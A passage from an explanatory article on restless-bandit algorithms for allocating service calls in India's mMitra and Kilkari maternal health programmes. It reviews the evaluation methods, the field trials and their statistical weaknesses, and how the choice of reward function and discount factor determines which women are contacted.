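which is large if the new policy would have been likelier than the old one to do what staff actually did.

These weights vary widely. Under the old policy, a woman had about a 2.8% chance of a call in any week. If staff phoned her and the new policy would certainly have done the same, that week multiplies her weight by 35, and two such weeks multiply it by about 1,260. If staff phoned her but the new policy would not have, her weight falls to zero. The evidence about calls therefore comes from the few women whom both policies would phone. Two unrelated lists of 18 women out of 639 have an average overlap of about 0.5 women.

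Dividing by the average weight makes the estimate less variable, but this requires several histories of the same group to average over. ARMMAN has only one history per group, so the weights cancel and every policy gets the same score. Wang and colleagues instead treated each week as a separate history and used only that week's ratio. This is valid if the mix of engaged and non-engaged women stays the same from week to week. They argue that the mix was nearly constant because the women had already been enrolled for a few weeks. However, the programme makes service calls because engagement declines, which would change the mix.

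The alternative is to build a simulator from the observed transitions. Its results vary less, but someone has to fill in the transitions missing from the records, including many that follow a call.

Even a randomised trial gives a noisy comparison, because whether staff phone one woman depends on who else is in her group. Mate, Wilder and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation*, reduce the noise by reassigning participants between groups after a trial, when the records show what the outcome would have been. They prove that the resulting estimate is unbiased and has lower variance.

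Wang and colleagues estimated off-policy that 126 calls over seven weeks led women to listen to about 15 more messages under two-stage learning and about 50 more under decision-focused learning. Choosing women at random also gained about 15, so two-stage learning's more accurate predictions brought no improvement over chance. The comparison favoured decision-focused learning because its training maximised the same kind of estimate, though on different women. Decision-focused learning also did better in the simulator, and on synthetic data its lead was larger when there were fewer histories to learn from. Verma and colleagues later compared the two methods in a field trial.

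### The reward enters the predictions

Two-stage learning uses the reward only after the predictions are finished, so a programme that changes the reward can keep the predicted probabilities and recompute the indices. In decision-focused learning, $\hat V$ and the index both depend on the reward, so the reward affects the network's weights. If 30 seconds of listening turned out to be a poor measure of what a woman learns, the programme would have to retrain the network, because training would have made its predictions of some women's behaviour less accurate in order to increase that measure.

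Decision-focused learning also makes mistakes harder to find. Staff can compare two-stage predictions with listening records and treat a mismatch as an error, but with decision-focused learning a mismatch may instead be a deliberate result of the training. Verma and colleagues conclude from five years of work with ARMMAN that decision quality should come before predictive accuracy, which is reasonable if the reward is right.

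The choice of training method also affects who gets called. Wang and colleagues compared the women whom each method selected in simulation, with the same reward in both cases:

| Women selected for calls | Two-stage | Decision-focused | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gestational age | 24.3 weeks | 17.2 weeks | below 0.01 |
| Already given birth | 13% | 2.8% | below 0.01 |
| Enrolled at a hospital | 30% | 53% | below 0.01 |
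| Owns the phone herself | 86% | 82% | 0.04 |
| Average income | 10,560 rupees | 11,190 rupees | 0.20 |

The paper's main text also gives "22% vs 37%" for gestational age without explaining what the percentages measure, so the averages in its appendix are the safer figures. Wang and colleagues argue that their method is not biased by income, citing the income result and the fact that 94% of the women selected by both methods were below the international poverty line. They regard the other differences as closer to health status than to social disadvantage. That is less clear for place of enrolment, where the share of selected women who had enrolled in the community instead of at a hospital fell from 70% to 47%. If women who enrol in the community have less contact with health services, the new method moves calls away from women who may need them more, and comparing incomes would not reveal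 this.

### Using longer histories

All these methods assume that this week's state is enough to predict next week's, but this does not hold in ARMMAN's records. Danassis and colleagues replaced the four probabilities with a neural network that forecasts a woman's listening from her previous eight weeks of listening and calls. The network forecasts how many weeks each woman would stay above the engagement threshold if staff phoned her now and never again, and how many if they never phoned her. Her score is the first number divided by the second.

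In a simulation based on the records of 2,252 women, with about 45 calls a week, this rule prevented 91% more engagement drops than the Whittle index. It also reached 72% of the women at high risk of dropping out, against 30% for the index. There are reasons to discount the size of this advantage. Whenever a simulated woman's calls differed from her real ones, a second forecasting network supplied her behaviour, so the rule was tested partly on the output of the same kind of model it uses. The forecasts were also off by 0.20 on average, which is large relative to the engagement threshold of 0.25. And a ratio is an odd measure of benefit, because it ranks a woman whose engagement would increase from one week to three above a woman whose engagement would increase from ten weeks to twenty.

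Some programmes have only listening history to learn from. Kilkari, a government programme that ARMMAN runs for about three million subscribers at a time, holds no demographic data. In *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program*, Lalan, Verma and colleagues found that six weeks of history described subscribers' behaviour up to 15% better than one week, and they adapted the forecasting method to use the longer history. They estimated the effects of contact from 148 visits by community health workers, after which listening rose by 16%, and 1,519 reminder calls, after which it rose by 5%. They counted a visit only if the woman rang a number to report it, and a reminder call only if she answered. These women are probably more engaged than average, so the estimates may not hold for those who have stopped listening.

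### Planning for wrong estimates

Most methods plan as if their estimates were exact. *Optimizing Treatment Allocation to Maximize the Health of a Population* uses machine learning on detailed medical histories to predict how patients will change, then treats the predictions as known. Killian, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Restless and Uncertain*, instead give each probability a range and look for the policy with the smallest maximum *regret* across those ranges. Regret is the reward a policy loses compared with the best policy the planner could have chosen knowing the true probabilities.

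Minimising the largest possible regret leads to less cautious choices than guarding against the worst outcome. Suppose a call to one woman gains between 0 and 0.6 engaged weeks, and a call to another certainly gains 0.25. Guarding against the worst outcome means choosing the second call, since the first might gain nothing. But choosing the second could forgo as much as 0.35 weeks, while choosing the first could forgo at most 0.25, so minimising the largest possible regret means choosing the first.

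With thousands of women, nobody can check every combination of probabilities. Killian and colleagues alternate between two learning algorithms, one that searches for a good policy and one that searches for probabilities that make that policy perform badly, until neither improves much. In a simulation based on ARMMAN's programme, the maximum regret was about half that of the best alternative. The probability ranges were 0.5 wide, which suits a programme that has very little information. A programme with better data would gain less from the method. The method also gives implausible combinations within the ranges as much weight as likely ones.

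### Learning while the programme runs

A programme can also learn from its own calls as it makes them, commonly through *Thompson sampling*. The planner keeps a range of plausible values for each unknown probability and draws one at random, with more plausible values more likely to be drawn. It then acts as if that value were true and updates the range with the result. This way, the planner tries uncertain options from time to time. *Risk-Aware Decision Making in Restless Bandits* (2024) proves that the total loss from learning this way grows only with the square root of time, so the average loss per period shrinks towards zero.

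Getting close to zero can take longer than anyone stays enrolled. Killian and colleagues say that earlier online methods for restless bandits need tens of thousands of samples, while a course of tuberculosis treatment has a few dozen rounds. Mate and colleagues rejected such methods for the same reason.

Online learning suits decisions that a programme makes often and where a mistake does little harm, such as the time of day for an automated message. Kilkari makes up to nine attempts a week to reach each woman. In simulation, Lalan and colleagues cut the average number of attempts needed from 4.9 to 2.5 within six weeks by learning which of seven time slots each woman prefers. *Bayesian Collaborative Bandits with Thompson Sampling for Improved Outreach* (2024) pools what it learns about call times across women, and *Learning to Call* (2025) tested a collaborative method for delivering messages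 in a field trial.

Recent work also drops the assumption that the probabilities stay fixed while the planner learns them. *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) allows them to change over time, and *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) treats adherence as affected by the interventions themselves. In *Lagrangian Relaxation for Multi-Action Partially Observable Restless Bandits* (2025), some kinds of contact reveal more about a person's health than others, so the choice of contact also affects how much the planner learns.

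When a programme uses service calls to explore, particular women lose out. In the earlier three-woman example, phoning C instead of A to learn about women like C loses about 0.7 engaged weeks. A may leave the programme before staff can use what they learned from the call, in which case the benefit goes to women who enrol later. But a programme that never explores cannot discover that it has underestimated how well a group responds to calls, because staff don't phone the group's members, get no new evidence about them, and so continue to pass them over.

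As a compromise, a programme can choose a few calls each week at random. If ARMMAN set aside 5% of its 225 weekly calls, it would make about 585 random calls a year, or about 15 for each of 40 clusters. That is enough to reveal a large error, but too few to rank clusters that respond similarly. The random calls would also make off-policy evaluation more reliable, because the programme would know the exact probability of each one.

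## What happened when a health programme used a restless bandit?

ARMMAN tested a restless bandit in the mMitra programme in 2021, then used one every week from April 2022. *Expanding impact of mobile health programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2023) calls this the first deployment of the method in public health. About 40% of women gradually stopped engaging with the programme (Google Research, *Using ML to Boost Engagement with a Maternal and Child Health Program*, 2022), and ARMMAN wanted its service calls to slow that decline.

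### The 2021 trial

Mate and colleagues randomly divided 23,003 women, who had enrolled between mid-February and mid-March 2021, into three groups. In the first, staff phoned the women with the highest Whittle indices. In the second, staff made the same number of calls in order of enrolment, the kind of simple rule that organisations like ARMMAN often use. In the third, which received usual care, staff phoned only women who asked for a call. Women in all three groups could ask for one by ringing ARMMAN and hanging up.

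From 26 April, staff phoned about 225 women a week in each of the first two groups, without knowing which group a woman belonged to. After seven weeks they had phoned about 20% of each group.

The outcome was the number of *engagement drops*. Let $E_{i,t}$ be 1 if woman i is engaged in week t and 0 if she is not, with week 0 just before the calls began. A group's cumulative drops are

$$\sum_{t=1}^{7}\sum_{i}\left(E_{i,0}-E_{i,t}\right).$$

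If a woman was engaged at the start, each later week in which she is not engaged adds one drop to the total. If she was not engaged at the start, each week in which she listens subtracts one. The total therefore counts weeks rather than women, and a drop does not mean that anyone left the programme. ARMMAN's web page *mMITRA* makes this unclear by describing the result as a fall of up to 32% in the risk of drop-offs among women at high risk of dropping out.

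Mate and colleagues give the starting counts, the 1,944 drops under usual care, and the drops prevented. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

| | Bandit | Order of enrolment | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7,668 | 7,668 | 7,667 |
| Engaged at the start | 3,571 | 3,647 | 3,661 |
| Cumulative drops | 1,322 | 1,843 | 1,944 |
| Drops prevented, against usual care | 622 | 101 | – |
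| Engaged weeks gained per call | 0.39 | 0.06 | – |
| Total engaged weeks | 23,675 | 23,686 | 23,683 |

The bandit group had 32.0% fewer drops than the usual-care group (p = 0.044) and 28.3% fewer than the group phoned in order of enrolment (p = 0.098). Mate and colleagues treat both results as significant, but the second p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The percentages are shares of the decline in engagement, while the 622 prevented drops amount to less than 3% of the weeks in which the usual-care group was engaged.

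Staff made about 1,575 calls in each group, so the bandit gained about 0.4 engaged weeks per call. The trial followed each woman for an average of three or four weeks after her call, so this is roughly a ten-percentage-point rise in her chance of being engaged in each of those weeks. The 0.4 figure excludes any benefit after the seventh week.

Mate and colleagues misprint one of their regression coefficients, which give the difference in drops per woman for each comparison. For the bandit against the fixed order, the paper prints −0.0068, but dividing the difference of 521 drops by 7,668 gives 0.068, so the decimal point is off by one place. In the other two comparisons, the differences of 622 and 101 drops give 0.081 and 0.013, close to the printed −0.0819 and −0.0137. The p-value confirms the misprint, because −0.068 implies about the same standard error as in the other two comparisons,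 while −0.0068 would require a standard error about ten times smaller. The misprint does not affect the 28.3%, but Verma and colleagues repeat it in their 2026 account of the project.

The main result is uncertain. By the same arithmetic, its coefficient of −0.0819 and p-value of 0.044 imply a standard error of about 310 drops for the whole group. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 to about 1,240 prevented drops, or from almost zero to 0.8 engaged weeks per call.

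A more serious problem is that the bandit group began, by chance, with 90 fewer engaged women than the usual-care group. Counting drops from each group's own starting number therefore gives the bandit an advantage of 90 drops a week, or 630 over seven weeks, which is slightly more than the 622 it was credited with preventing. The total number of weeks of engagement was almost exactly the same in all three groups.

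Mate and colleagues measured drops in engagement because the groups started unequal. Their adjustment is correct if the gap of 90 women would have lasted all seven weeks without calls. But engagement changes from week to week, so a chance gap tends to close. If half of the gap would have remained on average, the bandit's true gain would be about 307 engaged weeks, or 0.2 per call. The regression adjusts for registration details such as age and income, but Mate and colleagues do not list the starting state as one of its variables. Including it would show how much of the gap to expect in later weeks.

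In the first week, all calls in the bandit group went to women who were not engaged, while 36% of calls in the fixed-order group went to women who were already listening. A simpler rule, such as phoning only women who had stopped listening, in order of enrolment, might have achieved some of the same gain, but the trial did not test one. Among the women who were not engaged when staff phoned them that week, 31.2% in the bandit group were engaged by week seven, against 13.7% in the fixed-order group. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of the calls, because the bandit selected women who were predicted to return after a call, and some of them would have returned anyway.

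### From a trial to a weekly system

ARMMAN and Google turned the trial software into SAHELI, whose name means "female friend" in Hindi and stands for System for Allocating Healthcare-resources Efficiently given Limited Interventions. Health workers registered women at home or in hospital, and a telecoms company sent the automated messages and logged how long each woman listened. At the start of each week, a program on Google's cloud service read the anonymised records, looked up every woman's index and produced a list of women to phone. A mobile app then divided the list at random among the health workers based on their availability. The health workers tried to phone each woman up to three times.

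In 2023, about 20,000 women enrolled each month, and staff could make 1,000 calls a week, enough to call a little over one in five of them.

Before the launch, Verma and colleagues removed some groups of women from the training data because network outages had caused sudden spikes and dips in their listening. The system also did not select women for calls if they had not listened to any message in the past six weeks, because many of them had given a wrong number or were not pregnant. This avoids wasted calls, but it also excludes some women who have simply stopped listening.

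ARMMAN also extended the minimum gap between calls to the same woman from three weeks to twelve after pilot tests. In those tests, 30% of women who were not engaged started listening again after a first call, but only 20% did so after a second call three weeks later. This comparison may understate the value of a second call, since the women who need one include those whom the first failed to persuade.

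A longer gap needs more "sleeping" states. A twelve-week gap increased each woman's model from 8 states to 26, which made the indices slow to compute. The team made the calculation 25 times faster by treating a woman as permanently unavailable after one call, which reduced the model to four states. This leaves out the value of any later call, but the loss is small in a programme where few women receive a second one.

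The deployed system assigned each newcomer to one of 20 clusters based on her registration details. Its predicted probabilities for her behaviour without calls were off by 0.40 on average. This is a large error, since guessing 0.5 for everyone could never be wrong by more than 0.5. Part of it arises because the predictions were compared with a few weeks of listening records, which give only a rough estimate of a woman's true probabilities. Waiting for six weeks of listening records before assigning women to clusters reduced the error only to 0.37 and put too many women into a few large clusters. Within a large cluster, the system would have had to choose at random among women with the same index. The team therefore kept using registration details, although this was slightly less accurate.

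Routine faults also affected the system, which once performed poorly because ARMMAN had changed the format of its database. The researchers concluded that even a successful pilot does not carry over unchanged into routine use.

Verma, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Impact of Mobile Health Programs*, asked health workers about the system in 24 interviews and two focus groups. One worker explained why the calls were useful: "Women don't remember that they registered by the time they go home." The team also reached 306 women a year after a service call. Of the 134 who remembered it, half said they listened more regularly after learning about the programme, another 28 said it had helped to correct a delivery date, change the time of the messages or update a phone number, and 30 said it had not really helped. These answers suggest how a call works, but more than half of the women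 reached did not remember the call.

To test SAHELI in use, Verma and colleagues followed 5,000 women for twelve weeks and compared them with an equally large group who received no service calls. The two groups had similar backgrounds and the same number of engaged women at the start, but the paper describes them as matched, not randomised. The SAHELI group had 328 more engagements than the comparison group, which had 1,075 drops. That difference is equivalent to 30.5% fewer drops, or about one extra engaged week for every fifteen women.

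The SAHELI group also listened for 59,336 seconds longer in total, which the paper presents as 46.4% more exposure to the messages. That percentage is the gain divided by the fall in listening in the group without calls, not by the total time its members spent listening. The gain averaged 12 seconds per woman over three months, a small part of one message. Among the quarter who had listened least before the calls began, it was 39 seconds.

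The programme reached far fewer women than planned. The 2022 paper reports 100,000 and the 2023 paper 130,000, and both forecast one million by the end of 2023. Verma and colleagues report a final total of more than 350,000 mothers when the project ended in summer 2025. At 1,000 calls a week, staff would have made about 170,000 calls by then, so the total probably counts all the women the system chose from, not only those staff phoned.

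### The decision-focused trial

The first field trial of decision-focused learning took place while SAHELI was already running. In *Case Study*, Verma, Mate and colleagues trained two neural networks on the records of 19,000 women from the first five months of 2022, one with decision-focused learning and the other with two-stage learning. They then divided 9,000 more recent enrollees into three groups of 3,000. In two groups, staff phoned 300 women a week for six weeks, with a different network choosing the women in each group. The third group received no service calls. The researchers gave all three groups the same mix of starting states, which prevented a repeat of the 2021 imbalance.

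| | Decision-focused | Two-stage | No service calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative drops | 1,205 | 1,584 | 1,765 |
| Drops prevented | 560 | 181 | – |
| Reduction | 31% | 10% | – |
| Engaged weeks gained per call | 0.31 | 0.10 | – |
| p-value, against no service calls | 0.024 | 0.48 | – |

The decision-focused group had 560 fewer drops than the group without calls and 379 fewer than the two-stage group. The 2026 account by Verma and colleagues mistakenly gives 560 as the difference between the decision-focused and two-stage groups. The figures in the original paper show that 560 is the difference from the group without calls. Dividing 560 by that group's 1,765 drops gives the 31% reduction, and dividing it by 3,000 women gives 0.19, the regression coefficient for the same comparison.

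Verma and colleagues stress that decision-focused learning had a significant effect and two-stage learning did not, but this doesn't establish that one method is better than the other. The two methods differed by 379 drops, or about 0.13 per woman. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.085 for comparing any two groups, so a direct test would give a p-value of about 0.14. The trial provides reasonable evidence that calls chosen by decision-focused learning help, but much weaker evidence that they help more than calls chosen by two-stage learning.

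The two-stage result is also disappointing compared with the first trial, in which a two-stage method gained about four times as much per call. The 2022 trial reached up to 60% of each group, compared with 20% in the first trial, so staff had to go further down the list to women with a lower predicted benefit. But both estimates are uncertain enough that the true gains per call could be equal.

Two further comparisons favour decision-focused learning. Women in the decision-focused group listened to each message for an average of 17 seconds longer in the two weeks after a service call than in the two weeks before, against 7 seconds longer in the two-stage group, a significant difference. However, the two methods phoned different women, and a woman phoned when she is listening unusually little will tend to listen more afterwards even if the call has no effect. A before-and-after comparison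 cannot separate this tendency from the effect of the call.

The researchers also estimated each woman's true probabilities from her behaviour during the trial and used them to produce a new list. The decision-focused list shared 41% of its names with this new list, and the two-stage list shared 22%. Decision-focused learning had a larger average error than two-stage learning over the whole group (0.31 against 0.25) but a slightly smaller one for the women at the top of the list (0.35 against 0.37), which is the trade-off it is designed to make. The estimates are rough, though, because each woman contributed only a few weeks of data and most of those weeks did not follow a call.

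### Why these trials are noisy and how to analyse them better

About 80% of the women in the first trial's bandit group never received a service call from the system. The bandit could not have affected them, but their listening still rose and fell, which added noise to the ordinary comparison. The standard error was about 310 drops, so two groups treated identically would often differ by 300.

Standard significance tests also assume independent observations, but the women in a group compete for the same calls, so the p-values may be wrong. Mate and colleagues argue that a trial provides only one independent sample of how a policy performs on a group, however many women take part.

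Their reassignment estimator, published two years after the first trial, mainly reduces the noise from women whom the policy does not affect. Suppose one woman in the bandit group and one in the usual-care group received no calls during the trial, and neither would have received one if they had swapped groups. Swapping them would leave every call in the trial the same, so everyone's outcomes would be as likely as before. The analyst therefore knows the result of this hypothetical trial without running it, and can average it with the actual result.

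Doing this for every possible swap would take far too long, but the analyst can use priority scores to avoid it. Each week, the cut-off in each trial group is the lowest score among the women called. A woman can be swapped if, under both policies, her scores were at or above the cut-offs in every week she was called and below them in every other week. The analyst then replaces each swappable woman's outcome with the average for all swappable women called in exactly the same weeks.

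In an invented example, each group has five swappable women who received no call. By luck, four stay engaged in the bandit group and two in the other group. In the ordinary comparison, the bandit appears to have kept two more women engaged. After averaging, each of the ten women counts as 0.6, so both groups score 3 and the false advantage disappears.

In simulations based on tuberculosis patients, staff could contact 3% of patients in each of ten rounds. The method reduced the variance of a comparison between the Whittle index and the one-step rule from 2,348 to 728. Matching that precision by repeating the trial would have taken four trials. The advantage was generally smaller when staff could contact more patients, because the choice of policy then left fewer patients unaffected.

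The method raised the 2021 trial's estimate from 622 prevented drops to 815, or about 0.5 engaged weeks per call. Pooling the swappable women should also even out chance differences in where they started, so the higher estimate is evidence that the starting imbalance doesn't explain the whole result. But Mate and colleagues give no confidence interval for the new estimate, and it could still be too high even though the method is more precise.

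Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*, take a more direct route by leaving out everyone the policy would not choose. If the policy chooses m women in each group, their estimate of the gain per call is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{i\in S_{\text{policy}}}Y_i-\sum_{i\in S_{\text{control}}}Y_i\right),$$

where $Y_i$ is a woman's outcome, $S_{\text{policy}}$ is the set of women whom the policy chose and staff phoned, and $S_{\text{control}}$ is the set whom the same policy would have chosen in the group without calls. In simulations, the confidence intervals were usually less than half as wide as with the ordinary comparison. With very few calls, the ordinary intervals were up to eight times as wide.

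According to Boehmer and colleagues, the 2022 trial used so many calls because the ordinary comparison has little statistical power when calls are few. The extra calls made the trial expensive and lowered the average benefit of a call. With the better estimator, a programme could test a policy using the number of calls it can normally make.

Boehmer and colleagues also prove that confidence intervals for the ordinary comparison can be made valid in large trials with a single round of calls. The proof does not cover calls over several weeks, so they extended the method to that case and checked it by simulation. Their reanalysis of the decision-focused trial confirmed its original conclusions, so those conclusions are unlikely to have come only from an unsuitable test.

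The trials have limits that better statistics cannot remedy. The longest comparison lasted twelve weeks, while mMitra's messages continue until a year after the birth. In the decision-focused trial, the decision-focused group stayed ahead during the four weeks of follow-up after the calls stopped, but this is little evidence about the following months. All the women belonged to one organisation's programme. The people who built the system also ran the trials, and two of them co-wrote both reanalyses. They published their code and many unfavourable details, but no independent team has repeated the trials.

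The trials also scored the bandit on the quantity it maximises, the number of engaged weeks. This is a fair test of whether the model can increase that number, but not of whether the increase is worthwhile. ARMMAN later examined that question by surveying women about their health behaviour.

### Kilkari and the years after SAHELI

Kilkari offered a chance to use the same idea on a far larger scale. When Lalan and colleagues compared the two programmes, Kilkari covered 18 Indian states and territories and had about sixteen times as many subscribers as mMitra, which served about 200,000 women in Mumbai. Kilkari also loses women faster. Its system automatically removes anyone who listens to less than a quarter of the messages for six weeks, and more than half of the women who enrolled in Odisha in January 2022 were out of the programme within six months.

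Kilkari could not use SAHELI's model unchanged, because the model needed registration details that Kilkari lacks and allowed for only one kind of contact. Lalan and colleagues designed a replacement called CHAHAK, which chooses between a home visit by a community health worker, an automated reminder call and no contact. It uses forecasts of each woman's listening to score her for each kind of contact, then solves an optimisation problem to allocate the visits and reminders. They assumed there would be enough visits for 1% of subscribers and enough reminders for 1%.

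Lalan and colleagues tested CHAHAK only in simulation, using records from Odisha. ARMMAN says on an undated page of its website that a Google DeepMind team is developing models for Kilkari free of charge and that it will use them once India's health ministry approves.

ARMMAN's *Quarterly Impact Report* for January to March 2026 mentions neither SAHELI nor CHAHAK. Kilkari reached about 2.8 million women in those months. mMitra continues in 38 public health facilities in Mumbai, under the name MaMitra, and in five hospitals in Pune, under its own name. The AI tools in the report are chatbots. One answers questions from more than 6,500 pregnant women and new mothers, and another gives health workers clinical guidance. In both cities the programme now focuses on following women with high-risk pregnancies, so medical risk, which was not part of SAHELI's reward, has become a main reason for selecting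 a woman for attention.

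## How does the reward function decide who is contacted?

SAHELI's reward did not include medical risk, so the system could not favour a woman because her pregnancy was dangerous. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) reports, from interviews with ARMMAN staff, that the bandit gave similar priority to mothers at very different risk of complications. The paper calls this counterintuitive, because mothers at lower risk have more resources and social networks to rely on. The bandit gave them similar priority because the default reward is the same for every woman.

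### Only differences in reward matter

In the two-state model, the reward affects a woman's index only through r, the reward for an engaged week minus the reward for a week that is not engaged. If she is not engaged now, her index is

$$W(0)=r\times\frac{\gamma\,(b_0-a_0)}{1-\gamma\,(a_1-a_0)}.$$

As before, her chance of being engaged next week without a call is $a_0$ if she is not engaged now and $a_1$ if she is. If she is not engaged now and gets a call, her chance is $b_0$.

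Adding the same number of points to both states leaves r unchanged. If a programme gave a woman 100 extra points every week, whatever she did, her discounted total would rise by 100/(1 − γ) under every policy, so the differences between policies would stay the same. Rewards of 1 and 0, 101 and 100, or 0 and −1 therefore all give the same index.

The extra points leave the index unchanged only if they apply in every state, including having left the programme if the model has such a state. Kilkari removes women who listen too little for six weeks, so a point for each week of enrolment would reward avoiding removal and change the index.

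Multiplying r by a positive number multiplies the index by the same number. Doubling r for everyone therefore doubles every index and leaves the order the same, but doubling it for one woman doubles only her index. The ranking depends on the ratio of one person's r to another's, which is what people usually mean by a *weight*.

### How large a weight has to be

The earlier example comparing the index with the one-step rule also illustrates the effect of a weight. Of its three women, A responds well to a call, B is hard to reach, and C usually comes back without a call. When none of them is engaged, their indices under the default reward are 0.973 for A, 0.325 for B and 0.297 for C.

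Suppose staff can make one call, and the programme wants to favour B because she is much poorer than the others. If it gives her engaged weeks a weight of 2, her index rises to 0.651, but staff still phone A. With a weight of 3, her index rises to 0.976 and staff phone B. Staff phone B only if the weight exceeds 2.99, the ratio of A's original index to B's.

If staff could make two calls, they would phone A and B at any weight for B above 0.91, so raising that weight to 3 or 30 would not change who gets a call. In general, a woman gets a call if her weight times her original index exceeds the week's cut-off, which depends on the budget and on everyone else's state.

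A weight that changes the list lowers the total expected engaged weeks. Phoning B instead of A loses 0.97 expected engaged weeks and gains 0.33. A programme that sets B's weight at 3 has judged this trade worthwhile.

Errors in the predictions can reverse that decision. If the programme estimated B's chance of returning after a call at 0.19 instead of 0.20, a weight of 3 would give her an index of only 0.911, and staff would phone A instead. A programme can't tell how strong a weight is without knowing how accurate its predictions are.

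Grouping women into clusters makes the changes more abrupt. With 40 clusters and two states, the 2021 trial had at most 80 distinct scores. About 100 women in each cluster were not engaged at the start, and women in the same cluster shared the same score. If two clusters have scores of 0.50 and 0.48, raising the second cluster's weight from 1 to 1.04 doesn't change their order, but raising it to 1.05 moves about 100 women ahead of another 100. Staff made about 225 calls a week, so a change of 0.01 in a weight could redirect almost half of those calls.

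A reward can favour a group much more strongly than the instruction it is meant to express. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, used instructions such as to "slightly focus" on the oldest women while still prioritising everyone. Their handwritten reward for this instruction gives 0.1 points for each week a woman is engaged and 2 more if she is in the favoured group, so a favoured woman's engaged week is worth 2.1 points, 21 times as much as anyone else's. If B had that weight, her index would be 0.71 even in weeks when she was already listening, compared with 0.297 for C in weeks when C was not. Staff would therefore phone B first, although a call would raise her chance of listening by only 2 percentage points and would raise C's by 30.

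Very different weights can also produce nearly the same outcome. When Behari and colleagues instructed a language model to favour middle-aged speakers of Marathi, it proposed two rewards. One made a favoured woman's engaged week worth 36 times as much as anyone else's, and the other made it worth twice as much. In simulation, women aged 31 to 40 accounted for 82.8% of all engaged weeks under the first reward and 81.9% under the second. The lower weight may already have been enough to put the favoured women on the list, or this age group may have dominated the small sample of 48 women whatever the reward.

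*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) argues that a reward should be judged by the policy it leads to. To find out what a weight of 2 will do, a programme has to compute the new contact list and compare it with the old one.

A reward that combines two priorities can add or multiply them. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two favoured traits. Adding makes an engaged week worth 2 points for a person with both traits, 1 for a person with only one and 0 for a person with neither. Multiplying makes it worth 1 point for a person with both and 0 for everyone else. Under either reward, some people have an r of zero and therefore an index of zero, so staff would phone them only if calls were left over after everyone with a positive index. A request to prioritise some people can therefore end up excluding others. Behari and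 colleagues avoid this by giving everyone 0.1 points, though the favoured group may still receive all the calls.

### Giving points for the wrong state

Giving women points for having stopped listening can work against the aim of helping them, even if the points are meant to represent need. The planner maximises total points, and a woman who earns points by not listening would lose them if a call succeeded.

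Suppose A earns 1 point for a week when she is not engaged and 0 when she is. Her r is now −1. The two denominators in the index formulas also change places, because a call now does the most harm to the total when she is not engaged. Her index is then

$$W(0)=\frac{-\gamma\,(b_0-a_0)}{1-\gamma\,(b_1-b_0)}=\frac{-0.36}{0.685}=-0.53.$$

Here $b_1$ is the chance that she stays engaged if she is called. When she is engaged, her index is −0.12. If the budget is an upper limit, staff would never phone her. If they had to use every call, they would phone her only after everyone with a higher index. The attempt to help the woman who gains most from a call would therefore put her at the bottom of the list.

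Behari and colleagues illustrate their notation with a reward that gives 1 point to a woman aged 20 to 25 who is not engaged, 10 points to a woman of that age with a high-school education who is engaged, and 0 otherwise. The difference between a woman's reward when engaged and when not engaged, r, is 9 for those with a high-school education. It is −1 for the rest of the age group, so they would rank below all the older women, for whom r is 0. The example is not a recommendation. In their experiments, they told the language model to make the reward always positive and to make it rise when a woman becomes engaged.

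The mistake is easy to correct by subtracting a point for each week a woman in the group is not engaged or adding one for each week she is, which both give the same r. But such an error can be hard to notice in a longer formula with several traits. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, note that hand-designed rewards often lead to policies that do not behave as intended. Checking the sign of r for every group would catch this error before anyone used the reward.

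A programme may also value contact for its own sake, for instance because a call lets a woman ask questions. It could then give β points for the call itself. The planner would receive β for phoning and the imaginary payment λ for not phoning, and

$$\beta a+\lambda(1-a)=\beta+(\lambda-\beta)(1-a),$$

where a is 1 for a call and 0 otherwise. The bonus therefore raises the break-even payment, and with it the index, by exactly β in every state. A bonus of 0.65 for B would put her just ahead of A, as a weight of 3 does. But it would also raise her index when she is listening from 0.03 to 0.68, far above C's, so staff would keep phoning her after she had come back. With a weight of 3, her index when listening would be only 0.10. The bonus suits a programme that wants to stay in touch with B, and the weight suits one that wants her to listen.

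### How far ahead to look

The discount factor γ also affects who gets a call, because the benefits of a call last longer for some women than for others. The table gives the three women's indices when none of them is engaged and all have the default reward.

| Discount factor | A week counts half as much after | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 week | 0.308 | 0.111 | 0.158 | A, C, B |
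| 0.9 | 6.6 weeks | 0.973 | 0.325 | 0.297 | A, B, C |
| 0.99 | 69 weeks | 1.290 | 0.417 | 0.330 | A, B, C |

B ranks above C only when the discount factor is above about 0.83. Below that, the quick gain from phoning C outweighs the slower but longer-lasting gain from phoning B. A programme with two calls a week would therefore drop B if it cared mostly about the next few weeks. The discount factor isn't chosen using any trait of B's, but a low one disadvantages everyone who, like her, gains more slowly from a call but for longer.

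The choice of discount factor is partly factual. A programme might discount later weeks because a woman may have left by then. About 22% of mMitra's beneficiaries drop out in the first three months, a little under 2% a week, so dropout alone would justify a discount factor of about 0.98. Jain and colleagues used 0.99 in their experiments. A much lower factor expresses a preference for earlier benefits, and listening records can't show whether that preference is right. There might be good reasons for it, such as an important set of messages just before birth, but a discount factor favours earlier weeks regardless of how important their messages are.

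When someone leaves the programme also affects who is contacted. The standard index assumes that everyone stays for ever. In *Efficient Algorithms for Finite Horizon and Streaming Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, Mate, Biswas and colleagues (2021) modelled people who join at different times and leave after a known period. They proved that a person's index is low when little time remains, which they call *index decay*, and reported that an earlier method built for an endless programme performed much worse over short periods.

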